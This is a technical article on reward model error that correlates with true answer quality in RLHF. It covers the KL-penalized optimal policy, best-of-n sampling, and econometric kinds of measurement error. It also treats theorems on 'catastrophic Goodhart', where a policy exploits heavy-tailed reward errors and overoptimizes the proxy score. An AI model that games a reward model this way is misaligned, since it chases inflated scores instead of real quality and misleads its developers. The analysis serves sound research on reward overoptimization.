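# Reward model error that correlates with true quality, and what it does to optimization

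## How a reward model stands in for quality, and what the KL penalty does

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers train language models on these scores in areas where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, such as advice, explanation or conversation. The score estimates quality with some error. Standard results on how much harm the error can do assume that it is unrelated to quality, so that a good answer and a bad one are equally likely to get an inflated score. This is seldom true of real judges, many of whom favor long or confident answers, because length and confidence are related to how good an answer is. Econometricians, who find the same problem in survey data, call such error non-classical.

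### From preference labels to a score

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

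Comparisons are easier to collect than absolute grades, so the labels say only which of two answers a judge preferred. The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x have scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), then

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data set as probable as possible under this formula.

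The resulting reward model predicts the judges' choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labelers work under time pressure with ambiguous instructions, and may reward a confident wrong answer. More labels reduce the error from having too little data, but they don't fix this problem, because they also fit the network more closely to whatever the judges favor. Rewards that a program can check have a milder form of the problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that unit tests for code are always incomplete, and that automatic graders in mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps.

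Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the relation as a sum:

U = V + X.

Here V is the true utility of an answer, meaning how good it really is on the scale the designer cares about. U is the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes, and X is the error. A positive X means that the answer is overrated. (Some authors put the error on the other side. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, defines it as true utility minus learned reward, which reverses the sign.)

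Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the language model has only three possible answers. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Probability before training | V | X | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one vague sentence about sunlight and air | 60% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: a short, correct account of how air scatters light | 35% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C: four confident paragraphs about light reflected from the ocean | 5% | 0 | 4 | 4 |

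A judge who cared only about V would choose B over C 95% of the time. The scores in the last column correspond to judges who choose C over B 73% of the time. The reward model is right about two of the three answers and wrong about one that the untrained model rarely gives.

### The KL penalty and its exact optimum

Maximizing U without restraint would make the language model give answer C every time. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the reference policy π0, which is the language model as it was before reward training. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the probabilities with which a model gives its possible answers.) The price is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

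KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)).

The sum runs over all answers y to a prompt, and natural logarithms make the unit the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It grows quickly when the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave. Training then seeks the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E[U] is the average proxy reward of the answers drawn from π, and the penalty weight β sets the price. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026, though Shang and colleagues treat it as optional. Some developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

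This problem has an exact solution. Write η = 1/β for the optimization strength, and define a candidate policy

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(ηU(y))/Z, with Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(ηU(y)).

The number Z makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for U gives

U(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z.

Put this into J(π). The terms in log π0 cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

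The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It is called the tilted policy because it shifts the reference policy's probabilities toward high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) built a widely used training method on this formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π0 as a prior belief about what to answer and exp(ηU) as evidence that updates it. The derivation does not depend on where U came from, so *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same optimum for human preferences and for rewards that a program can check.

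With η = 1, the weights of the three answers about the sky are 0.6·e¹, 0.35·e³ and 0.05·e⁴, or about 1.63, 7.03 and 2.73. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 14%, 62% and 24%. The good answer has gained the most probability, but the confident wrong one is almost five times as likely as before.

Actual training only approaches this optimum, and reward model errors can affect its progress along the way. Shang and colleagues studied a simplified model of gradient training without a KL penalty. They proved that a policy can get stuck for a very long time on a mediocre answer that it already gives often. A reward model that underrates that answer can then speed up the improvement in true quality. The formula leaves out this effect because the tilted policy depends only on the scores, the reference policy and η, not on the course of training.

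### Why only differences within a prompt count

Adding a constant c(x) to the reward model's score for every answer to prompt x does not change the KL-regularized optimal policy. The addition multiplies the tilted policy's numerator and every term of Z by exp(ηc(x)), so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma. They also state a second lemma, that the constant does not change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, because these depend only on the difference between two scores. The constant therefore cannot be inferred from preference labels.

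A reward model may therefore overrate every answer to medical questions by three points and do no damage. It does damage when it overrates some answers to a question relative to others. The error X of each answer is the sum of the reference policy's average error on that prompt and the answer's deviation from that average, and only the deviation matters. In the example, the average error is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the deviation is −0.2 for A and B and +3.8 for C.

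Error and quality should be correlated among the answers to a single prompt, weighted by how often the reference policy gives each answer. Pooling answers from many prompts can be misleading. For example, a reward model might score answers too high on easy prompts, where the answers are also better. Error and quality would then be positively correlated across the pooled answers, even if the model got the differences in quality between answers to the same prompt exactly right. That correlation has no effect on the tilted policy.

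Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling η, so stretching a reward model's scores makes the optimization stronger even if β stays the same.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimize against a reward model without any training. In best-of-n sampling they draw n answers from the reference policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest U. The language model itself does not change, but the answers that reach the user follow a new distribution, which has its own KL divergence from π0. The usual formula for it is

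KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

It holds if no two answers tie and each is rare. Let q be the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, q is uniform between 0 and 1. All n draws fall below q with probability qⁿ, so the best of them has density n·q^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·q^(n−1)) under that density. Since the average of log q there is −1/n, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

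The KL divergence grows slowly with n, from 0.64 nats at n = 4 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is only about 10 nats.

For years researchers quoted the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is an upper bound and can be a loose one. In the paper's counterexample, there are two equally likely answers. Always picking the better one gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and no value of n can push it higher, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws, as is normal for long texts. The three answers about the sky do repeat, so the formula overstates their divergence. Best-of-4 returns B 68% of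 the time and C 19% of the time, at a true divergence of 0.50 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

### Overoptimization and tails

Raising η further in the sky example produces the pattern that gives this subject its practical interest.

| η | KL (nats) | A | B | C | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 33.8% | 53.6% | 12.6% | 2.45 | 1.95 |
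| 1 | 0.52 | 14.3% | 61.7% | 24.0% | 2.95 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.5% | 47.9% | 50.6% | 3.48 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.1% | 25.8% | 74.1% | 3.74 | 0.78 |

The proxy reward rises throughout. True utility rises at first, because weight moves from the vague answer to the correct one, and peaks at about 2.01 near η = 0.83. After that, the wrong answer gains weight at the expense of the correct one. Overoptimization, a term from Gao and colleagues, is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while true utility falls. It does not include the stage at which V rises more slowly than U. Lambert separates overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does score better on new prompts, but the higher scores no longer reflect what the designer wanted.

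The effect of optimization also depends on how likely extreme errors are. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed. Distributions that don't meet this condition, such as the normal and the exponential, are light-tailed. For example, if the tail probability is x⁻³ and t = 0.1, the product is only 0.02 at x = 100, but it is 61 at x = 200 and keeps growing.

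The tilt weights each answer by exp(ηU), the same quantity used in the definition of a heavy tail. If U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, Z is infinite for every positive η, and no tilted policy exists. But a language model with a limit on answer length has finitely many answers, so its scores are bounded and Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues therefore use the term for scores that closely follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

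### Why guarantees assume independent error

The weight exp(ηU) is the product of exp(ηV) and exp(ηX). If X is statistically independent of V among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, the second factor favors good and bad answers alike and drops out of the average of V. This simplifies the mathematics, so the usual guarantees, including the one that Kwa and colleagues prove for light-tailed error, assume independence. They add that the assumption "seems to be violated in practice". For example, if a judge adds half a point for every hundred words, the error is independent of quality only if good and bad answers have the same distribution of lengths, which they rarely do. On a hard question, the better answers tend to be longer because they include the necessary steps, so the judge overrates them most. When one sentence would have been enough, the extra words are padding, so the judge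 overrates the weaker answers most.

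## Kinds of measurement error known from econometrics

Like judges who give extra points for length, people who report last year's earnings in labor surveys make errors that depend on the true value. Economists could study these errors because employers had reported the same earnings to the government. They use the same sum, U = V + X, with V for true earnings, U for the survey answer and X for the error. The variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its mean. The covariance, Cov, is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. For a reward model, both are again calculated over the reference policy's answers to a single prompt.

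### Classical error

Most textbook discussions assume classical error:

E[X] = 0 and Cov(X, V) = 0.

Many authors require classical error to be fully independent of the true value, not just uncorrelated with it. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001), in *Measurement error in survey data*, also require it to be uncorrelated with the other variables in the analysis. By that standard, a judge's bonus for length is non-classical in any study that includes length as a variable, even if the bonus is uncorrelated with quality.

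With a covariance of zero the variances add up, so Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(X), and the scores spread more widely than the true qualities. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly some outcome Y, such as how often users return, depends on the quality of answers. The true relation is Y = a + bV + e, where e is unrelated to V and X. The researcher has only scores, and fits a straight line of Y on U by least squares. In a large sample its slope is

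Cov(Y, U)/Var(U) = b·Cov(U, V)/Var(U) = λb.

The factor λ = Cov(U, V)/Var(U) is the reliability ratio. Under classical error Cov(U, V) equals Var(V), so

λ = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)),

which is always below one. Economists call the resulting underestimate attenuation. If Var(V) is 4 and Var(X) is 1, λ is 0.8 and the estimated effect is 20% too small. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) gives the same formula for variables that a machine-learning model has predicted.

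If we replace Y with true quality V, λ is the slope of true quality on the reward model's score. At λ = 0.8, an answer that scores one point higher than another is on average 0.8 points better, because high scores are partly luck. The calibration curve m(u) gives the average quality of the reference policy's answers at each score u, and λ is the slope of the straight line that best fits this curve. Most of the answers used to fit the line have ordinary scores, so the curve may differ from it at the rare high scores that hard optimization favors.

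Classical error does much less damage when the score is the dependent variable. If a researcher compares the average scores of answers with and without citations, the error makes the estimated difference less precise but does not bias it.

Part of a reward model's error may well be classical. *When Predictions Become Regressors* separates measurement noise, which can differ between two cases with identical inputs, from model error, which comes from having learned the wrong function of the inputs. A language model that samples its verdicts produces measurement noise, and averaging several verdicts on the same answer reduces it. Model error recurs whenever the same features appear, and if those features are related to quality, as length is, the error probably is too.

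### Mean-reverting error

Bound and Krueger (1989), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, tested the classical assumption on American earnings. They linked the March 1977 and March 1978 rounds of the Current Population Survey, a large household survey that asked about earnings in the previous calendar year, to the payroll records that employers file with Social Security. Of 27,485 heads of household due for interviews in both years, they matched 18,048 across the two rounds, and 9,137 of those to Social Security records. They kept only private-sector employees who gave complete answers and worked in jobs that the records cover well, which left 2,924 men and 465 women.

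The payroll records cover earnings only up to the taxable maximum, $16,500 in 1977, and nearly half of the men earned more. Bound and Krueger therefore estimated the variances for the whole sample by maximum likelihood, assuming that log earnings and log reports were jointly normal. For men in 1977, the variance of true log earnings was 0.529, the variance of the error was 0.116 and their covariance was −0.104. Men with high earnings tended to under-report and men with low earnings to over-report, a pattern Bound and Krueger called mean-reverting error.

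Someone who knew only the two variances and assumed classical error would calculate

λ = 0.529/(0.529 + 0.116) = 0.82.

The covariance changes both parts of the fraction:

Cov(U, V) = 0.529 − 0.104 = 0.425,
Var(U) = 0.529 + 0.116 − 2 × 0.104 = 0.437,
λ = 0.425/0.437 = 0.97.

Mean reversion reduces the variance of the reports proportionally more than it reduces their covariance with the truth, so λ rises. When two men's reports differed by 10%, the true gap was on average almost 10%.

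A λ close to one does not make the reports accurate. The squared correlation between report and truth is 0.425²/(0.437 × 0.529), or 0.78, so more than a fifth of the variation in true earnings is missing from the reports. The slope of the report on the truth is 0.425/0.529, or 0.80, so a study that used the reports to measure what raises men's earnings would understate every effect by about a fifth if the error depended only on true earnings. Similarly, the score from a reward model with these variances would rise by only 0.8 points on average when quality improved by one point.

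Bingley and Martinello (2014), in *Measurement error in income and schooling, and the bias of linear estimators*, object to this kind of evidence because the official record may contain noise w of its own. A researcher who treats such a record as the truth calculates the error as X − w and compares it with V + w. Even when X and w are both classical, the covariance of these two quantities is −Var(w), so the noise in the record makes classical survey error look mean-reverting. Bingley and Martinello matched Danish survey answers to tax registers, allowed for noise in the registers, and could no longer reject classical error for income.

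The objection probably does not explain all of the American result. Noise in the payroll records would have to account for a fifth of the recorded variance to produce a covariance of −0.104 by itself. For women the covariance in 1977 was only −0.005, and Bound and Krueger saw no reason why the records should be better for women than for men. *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) also found mean reversion among workers at a single manufacturing company with detailed payroll records. Workers who had been unemployed for much of the year tended to overstate their earnings, perhaps because they gave the figure for a typical year. The same difficulty arises when a reward model is checked against expert ratings, because noise in those ratings will produce some of the apparent mean reversion.

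Language models that grade answers show similar patterns. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which they avoided the ends of the scale and bunched their scores in the middle. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model at a time to grade others on questions with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it could not give credit for questions that it got wrong itself. (These are errors about whole models, so they don't show how error varies among the answers to one prompt.)

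A scale with end points also produces mean reversion. Bingley and Martinello point out that error in a yes-or-no variable must be negatively correlated with the truth, because the error can only be zero or negative when the truth is 1, and zero or positive when the truth is 0. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. The answers were built so that the right verdict was known. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. Its average error was +0.104 where the truth was 0 (point missing) and −0.001 where it was 1 (point present), so the slope of error on truth was −0.105. The effect is weaker on a ten-point scale, but the error on an answer that deserves a 10 still cannot be positive.

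Mean reversion alone need not harm a language model trained on the scores. If the score were 0.8 times the true utility V plus a constant, the error would be perfectly negatively correlated with V, but every answer would keep its rank. Training on the score would then have the same effect as training on V with η one-fifth smaller.

### Optimal prediction error

Hyslop and Imbens (2000), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, start from the idea that a sensible respondent who knows their memory is poor may give a best estimate of the value they are asked for. The less they remember, the more that estimate leans toward what is usual for people like them.

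For a reward model, let F be everything about the prompt and the answer that the network can pick up. The best guess, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is

U = E[V | F],

the average true utility of all answers with the same features. Among answers that share F, the score U is a constant and the error X = U − V averages zero. The average of X·U is therefore zero as well, and so

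Cov(X, U) = 0.

Since V = U − X, it follows that

Cov(X, V) = Cov(X, U) − Var(X) = −Var(X).

Any error has a negative covariance with true quality. The same substitution gives Cov(U, V) = Var(U), hence λ = 1, and Var(U) = Var(V) − Var(X), so the scores vary less than the true qualities. Classical error makes the scores vary more than the true qualities.

An invented example has four equally likely answers to one prompt. The network can detect whether an answer is long, but not whether it contains mistakes. The last two columns are for a second network, trained on labels from judges who add two points for length.

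| Answer | V | U, trained on true quality | X | U, trained on biased labels | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with a mistake | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| Short, correct | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Long, with a mistake | 2 | 3 | +1 | 5 | +3 |
| Long, correct | 4 | 3 | −1 | 5 | +1 |

With true quality as the training target, answers that score 1 and 3 have average true qualities of 1 and 3, but the worst answer is still overrated and the best one underrated. The variances of true quality V, score U and error X are 2, 1 and 1, and Cov(X, V) is −1, which matches the formula.

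An imperfect score cannot have both classical and optimal prediction error. Classical error requires Cov(X, V) = 0, and optimal prediction requires Cov(X, U) = 0. If both held, Var(X) = Cov(X, U) − Cov(X, V) would be zero, leaving no error. Imperfect scores can therefore be right on average for answers of a given quality, or each score can equal the average quality of the answers that receive it, but not both.

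The consequences for regressions also reverse. In the published version of their paper, Hyslop and Imbens report that optimal prediction error does not bias the slope when the mismeasured variable is the explanatory variable, but biases it toward zero when that variable is the outcome. In the table, correct answers are worth two points more than answers with a mistake, but the network trained on true quality gives both groups the same average score. A developer who used this network to test whether a new training method reduces mistakes would find no effect, even if the method worked. Long answers are also worth two points more than short ones, and their average scores differ by the full two points because the network has access to length. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) warns economists of the same problem: estimates that have been pulled toward a common mean generally understate the effects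 of other variables on them, while the raw, noisier estimates do not.

Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, combines the two kinds of error:

U = E[V | F] + ε,

where ε is independent noise. The report then lacks the signal ζ = V − E[V | F] and contains the noise ε, so that

Var(U) = Var(V) − Var(ζ) + Var(ε).

Nalewaik's example is US economic growth. The government publishes a first estimate about a month after each quarter and revises it as better data arrive. Between 1984 and 2004 the first estimates varied the least, with a variance of 3.1 against 4.2 for the latest revision. Classical error would have made them vary the most, because they are the least accurate. Missing signal also weakened the apparent link with share prices. The slope of growth on earlier share-price changes was 0.14 with the first estimates and 0.21 with the revised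 ones.

The model fits the men in Bound and Krueger's data surprisingly well. It sets Cov(X, V) equal to −Var(ζ), so the 1977 error variance of 0.116 divides into 0.104 of missing signal and only 0.012 of noise. The 1976 figures fall just outside the model because the covariance of −0.089 is larger in magnitude than the error variance of 0.083. If the payroll records were right, the men's reports that year were slightly closer to the average than best guesses would have been.

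### What a reward model takes from its training

Developers who had true quality scores could fit a reward model to them by least squares, choosing the network that minimizes E[(U − V)²]. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this gives E[V | F], whose error is non-classical by construction. *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) describes the same property in ordinary regression, where predictions are too low for large outcomes and too high for small ones.

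This result doesn't require a perfect network. At the minimum of the squared error, neither adding a small constant to every score nor stretching all the scores slightly can reduce the error. Setting the derivative for the constant to zero gives E[X] = 0, and setting the derivative for the stretch to zero gives E[X·U] = 0, so Cov(X, U) = 0 and Cov(X, V) = −Var(X) again. This shorter argument covers only the training distribution as a whole. For the identities to hold among the answers to each prompt, the network has to come close to the best guess for that prompt. A network trained on finite data will also have fitted some chance patterns in its sample, which adds other kinds of error.

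Real labels contain the judges' biases. If a label is V + B, where B is the judge's error, least squares leads to

U = E[V | F] + E[B | F].

Label errors that the features cannot predict average out as the data grow. The predictable part of the bias stays, and the covariance becomes

Cov(X, V) = −Var(ζ) + Cov(E[B | F], V).

The added term can have either sign. In the table, the network trained on biased labels has learned the two-point bonus for length. Long answers are better there, so the bonus raises Cov(X, V) by exactly as much as the missing signal lowers it, and the covariance is zero. Testing only for a correlation between error and quality would therefore suggest that the error is classical, even though the network doesn't detect mistakes and rewards length too much. Its λ is 0.5, so a four-point gap in score corresponds to a two-point gap in quality. The error also depends on quality,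 since it is always +1 for the best and the worst answer, and either −1 or +3 for the two in between. Nalewaik treats the same problem as a statistical agency misusing its source data, and notes that the direction of the resulting bias is unclear unless one knows how the agency misuses the data.

Most reward models learn from choices between answers through the Bradley–Terry formula, so the least-squares identities no longer hold exactly, but missing signal still compresses the scores. Suppose unbiased judges compare the short answers in the table with the long ones and choose according to true utility. The four possible pairs have quality gaps of 0, 2, 2 and 4, for which the formula gives the long answer a 50%, 88%, 88% and 98% chance of winning. The network cannot tell these pairs apart, so it learns the average, 81%. This corresponds to a score gap of log(0.81/0.19), or about 1.46, while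 the average quality gap is 2, so λ is about 1.37. The score gap is smaller because the probabilities level off for large quality gaps, which lowers their average.

### Preference pairs and first differences

Economists who follow the same people over time often analyze changes from one year to the next, called first differences, instead of levels. This removes whatever stays constant for a person, including a habit of exaggerating. Similarly, when two answers to the same prompt are compared in a preference pair, any error they share cancels, as the constant c(x) does in the tilted policy.

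Shared signal cancels too. If the variances are the same in both years and the error is otherwise classical, the reliability of the difference is

λ = (1 − r)Var(V)/((1 − r)Var(V) + (1 − p)Var(X)),

where r is the correlation between the two true values and p the correlation between the two errors. Differencing lowers reliability whenever r is larger than p. Among Bound and Krueger's men, r was 0.78 and p was 0.40. Their estimates for men are below; the variances and covariance in the last row follow from their full covariance matrix.

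| | Var(V) | Var(X) | Cov(X, V) | λ if error is classical | λ with the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 0.458 | 0.083 | −0.089 | 0.844 | 1.016 |
| 1977 | 0.529 | 0.116 | −0.104 | 0.819 | 0.974 |
| Change | 0.223 | 0.121 | −0.079 | 0.648 | 0.775 |

Differencing removed more than half of the true variance and slightly raised the error variance. Bound and Krueger still found 0.775 encouraging, because many economists had believed that reported changes in earnings were mostly noise. At the manufacturing company, where the interviews were four years apart, the correlation of true earnings was only 0.45, so differencing reduced reliability less. By the same reasoning, comparisons between answers are most reliable for prompts where the answers really differ in quality.

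Economists can often choose between levels and differences, but in reward training only differences within a prompt affect the tilted policy. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 with reference labels for several answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved.

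Within prompts, the slope of score on label was 0.18. The product of the two regression slopes is the squared correlation, so λ, the slope of label on score, was 0.267²/0.18, or about 0.40. The variance shares then imply a λ of about 0.82 over all answers. A developer who checked the judge on the pooled data would expect a one-point lead in score to predict about twice as large a difference in label as it did within prompts, where the comparison mattered.

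Asking a judge to compare two answers directly works better than subtracting two separate scores. When scoring answers separately, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt often tied. Landesberg found that, of 7,000 matched pairs, 60% tied when the judge scored the answers separately and 4% when it was given both together. The share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates the 61%. But where the separate scores tied and the labels did not, the direct comparisons agreed with the labels in 78.5% of the cases the judge decided, so much of the missing signal had been lost in the scoring format.

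Neither method removes a bias that differs between the two answers, such as a bonus for length. That bias remains in the comparison after the quality the answers share cancels out.

The reliability ratio λ also depends on which answers the judge scores. Under classical error, it falls as Var(V) shrinks, even if the judge's errors stay the same. This is partly why Bound, Brown and colleagues expected measurement error to matter more within their single company, where pay varied little, than in the country at large. Zhu shows a strong effect of this kind on KR-20, a related statistic that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Reward training changes the answers, so a λ measured on the reference policy may not hold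 for the trained one, even without differential error, where the errors at a given quality also change.

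## What the KL penalty guarantees when error is independent of quality

Noise in a reward model's scores doesn't necessarily make a language model trained on them worse. If the error X is independent of true utility V among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, KL-regularized training improves V by exactly as much as perfect scores would at the same penalty weight β. The noise does use up KL divergence and inflate the proxy reward. Extreme errors can use up so much divergence that the guarantee is of little use. Kwa and colleagues proved six theorems on how this depends on the tails of the error distribution.

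### Independent error factors out

Let p(v) and q(x) be the distributions of utility and error under the reference policy. Independence means that an answer has utility v and error x with probability p(v)·q(x). The tilt multiplies this by exp(ηv)·exp(ηx), so after training the probability is p\*(v)·q\*(x), with

p\*(v) = p(v)·exp(ηv)/E[exp(ηV)] and q\*(x) = q(x)·exp(ηx)/E[exp(ηX)].

Here p\* does not involve the error at all. It is the distribution of V that training on V itself would produce.

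An invented example has four equally likely answers, in which every combination of utility (0 or 2) and error (−1 or +1) occurs once. With η = 1:

| V | X | U | Before training | Trained on U | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 25% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| 0 | +1 | 1 | 25% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 25% | 10.5% | 44.0% |
| 2 | +1 | 3 | 25% | 77.6% | 44.0% |

The policy trained on the noisy score gives the overrated good answer much more often than the underrated one. But both policies give a good answer 88% of the time.

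For any tilted policy, the KL divergence is η·E[U] − log Z, where the expectation is over the trained policy's answers. When error is independent of quality, both terms split into a part for quality V and a part for error X, so the total KL is the divergence from optimizing quality plus the divergence from optimizing error. In the example, each part is 0.33 nats. The average proxy reward rises from 1 to 2.52, and half of that rise comes from error.

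Independent error is therefore harmless at a fixed β but not at a fixed KL. Suppose V and X are both normal. Tilting a normal variable with variance σ² raises its mean by ησ² and costs η²σ²/2 nats. If a developer can spend D nats in total, solving for η gives

gain in V = √(2λD)·SD(V),

where SD is the standard deviation and λ the reliability ratio. At λ = 0.8, the developer gets 89% of the gain that perfect scores would bring for the same divergence. Someone who adjusts β during training to hold the KL near a target pays this price, while someone who leaves β alone does not.

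### Exponential tails are light, but not light enough

The factorization requires E[exp(ηX)] and E[exp(ηV)] to be finite. Normally distributed error meets this condition at every η. If the error instead has an exponential tail, P(X > x) = e^(−rx), then E[exp(ηX)] is r/(r − η) for η < r and infinite for η ≥ r, so a tilted policy exists only for β > 1/r.

This creates a problem for Theorem 4, which Kwa and colleagues state for the limit as β goes to zero. They assume that X and V are independent and light-tailed, that V has no upper bound and that U has a continuous distribution, and they conclude that the average of V goes to infinity. Their definition counts exponential tails as light. But if V is standard normal and X is exponential with r = 1, there is no optimum below β = 1, and the average of V under the tilted policy is η, which stays below 1. At η = 0.99, the average error is 100 and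 the KL divergence is 95 nats, but utility has risen by only 0.99.

The conclusion holds if E[exp(ηX)] and E[exp(ηV)] are finite for every η, and the factorization gives a short proof. For any level c, tilting multiplies the odds that an answer has V above c + 1 rather than below c by at least e^η. As η grows, nearly all of the probability lies above c, and because c was arbitrary, the average of V grows without bound. (The proof in the paper's appendix is circular because its last step relies on half the average of V being infinite.) For a language model with finitely many possible answers, the same argument shows that V approaches the best value available.

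Requiring error to be independent of quality is much stronger than requiring it to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light-tailed error meets the weaker condition, but strong selection still does not improve true quality.

### How a heavy-tailed score gets around the penalty

| Theorem | Setting | Tails | Needs independence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
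| 1 | Any distribution of numbers | Heavy | No | Any mean is possible at almost no KL |
| 2 | Any distribution of numbers | Light | No | The mean moves little if the KL is small |
| 3 | Language model with a KL penalty | Heavy-tailed U | No | Any average proxy reward is possible at almost no KL |
| 4 | Language model, β going to zero | Light-tailed X and V | Yes | V grows without limit |
| 5 | Selection above a threshold | X heavier than V | Yes | V falls back to its original average |
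| 6 | Selection above a threshold | X lighter than any exponential | Yes | V grows without limit |

The construction behind Theorem 1 starts from a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. It scales up the probability above a high value t to a total of c/t, and scales down the rest so that the total stays 1. The part above t then contributes more than (c/t)·t = c to the new mean.

The divergence is approximately

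(c/t)·log((c/t)/P(X > t)),

which is less than (c/t)·(−log P(X > t)). In a heavy-tailed distribution −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases. A policy can give an absurdly overrated answer once in a very long while, and the reward grows in proportion to t while the price of making the answer more likely grows only with its logarithm or a similarly slow function.

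With c = 10, the construction raises the mean by about 15 for a distribution with P(X > x) = x⁻³ above 1, and by about 10 for an exponential or a standard normal. The costs in nats are very different:

| Tail | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, x⁻³ | 1.06 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, e⁻ˣ | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Standard normal | 500 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

When values above t are given a total probability of c/t, the KL divergence approaches c for an exponential distribution as t grows. For a normal distribution, shifting the whole distribution takes less KL divergence than putting more probability on extreme values. For a power law, the mean can grow while the KL divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, giving values above t a total probability of t^(−0.8) instead of c/t.

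Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. A model can produce any distribution over finished texts by setting its next-token probabilities, and the proxy reward depends only on the finished text. If the new policy reweights texts by a factor that depends only on their reward, its KL divergence over texts equals the KL divergence over rewards. The penalized objective E[U] − β·KL then has no maximum for any penalty weight β.

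True utility hardly changes under such a policy, and independence plays no part in this. Because a tilted policy maximizes the penalized objective, every policy π satisfies

E[V] ≤ β·log Z + β·KL(π‖π0), with Z = E[exp(V/β)] under π0,

for any β > 0. If V is normal with mean zero, the best choice of β turns the right-hand side into √(2·KL)·SD(V). At 0.0003 nats, average utility can rise by at most 0.024 standard deviations, and by symmetry it cannot fall by more. This is the content of Theorem 2, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) likewise finds that the reward's tails under the reference policy limit the possible improvement. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in utility "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target. Their term refers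 to the loss of all benefit from training. The average answer is no worse than it was before.

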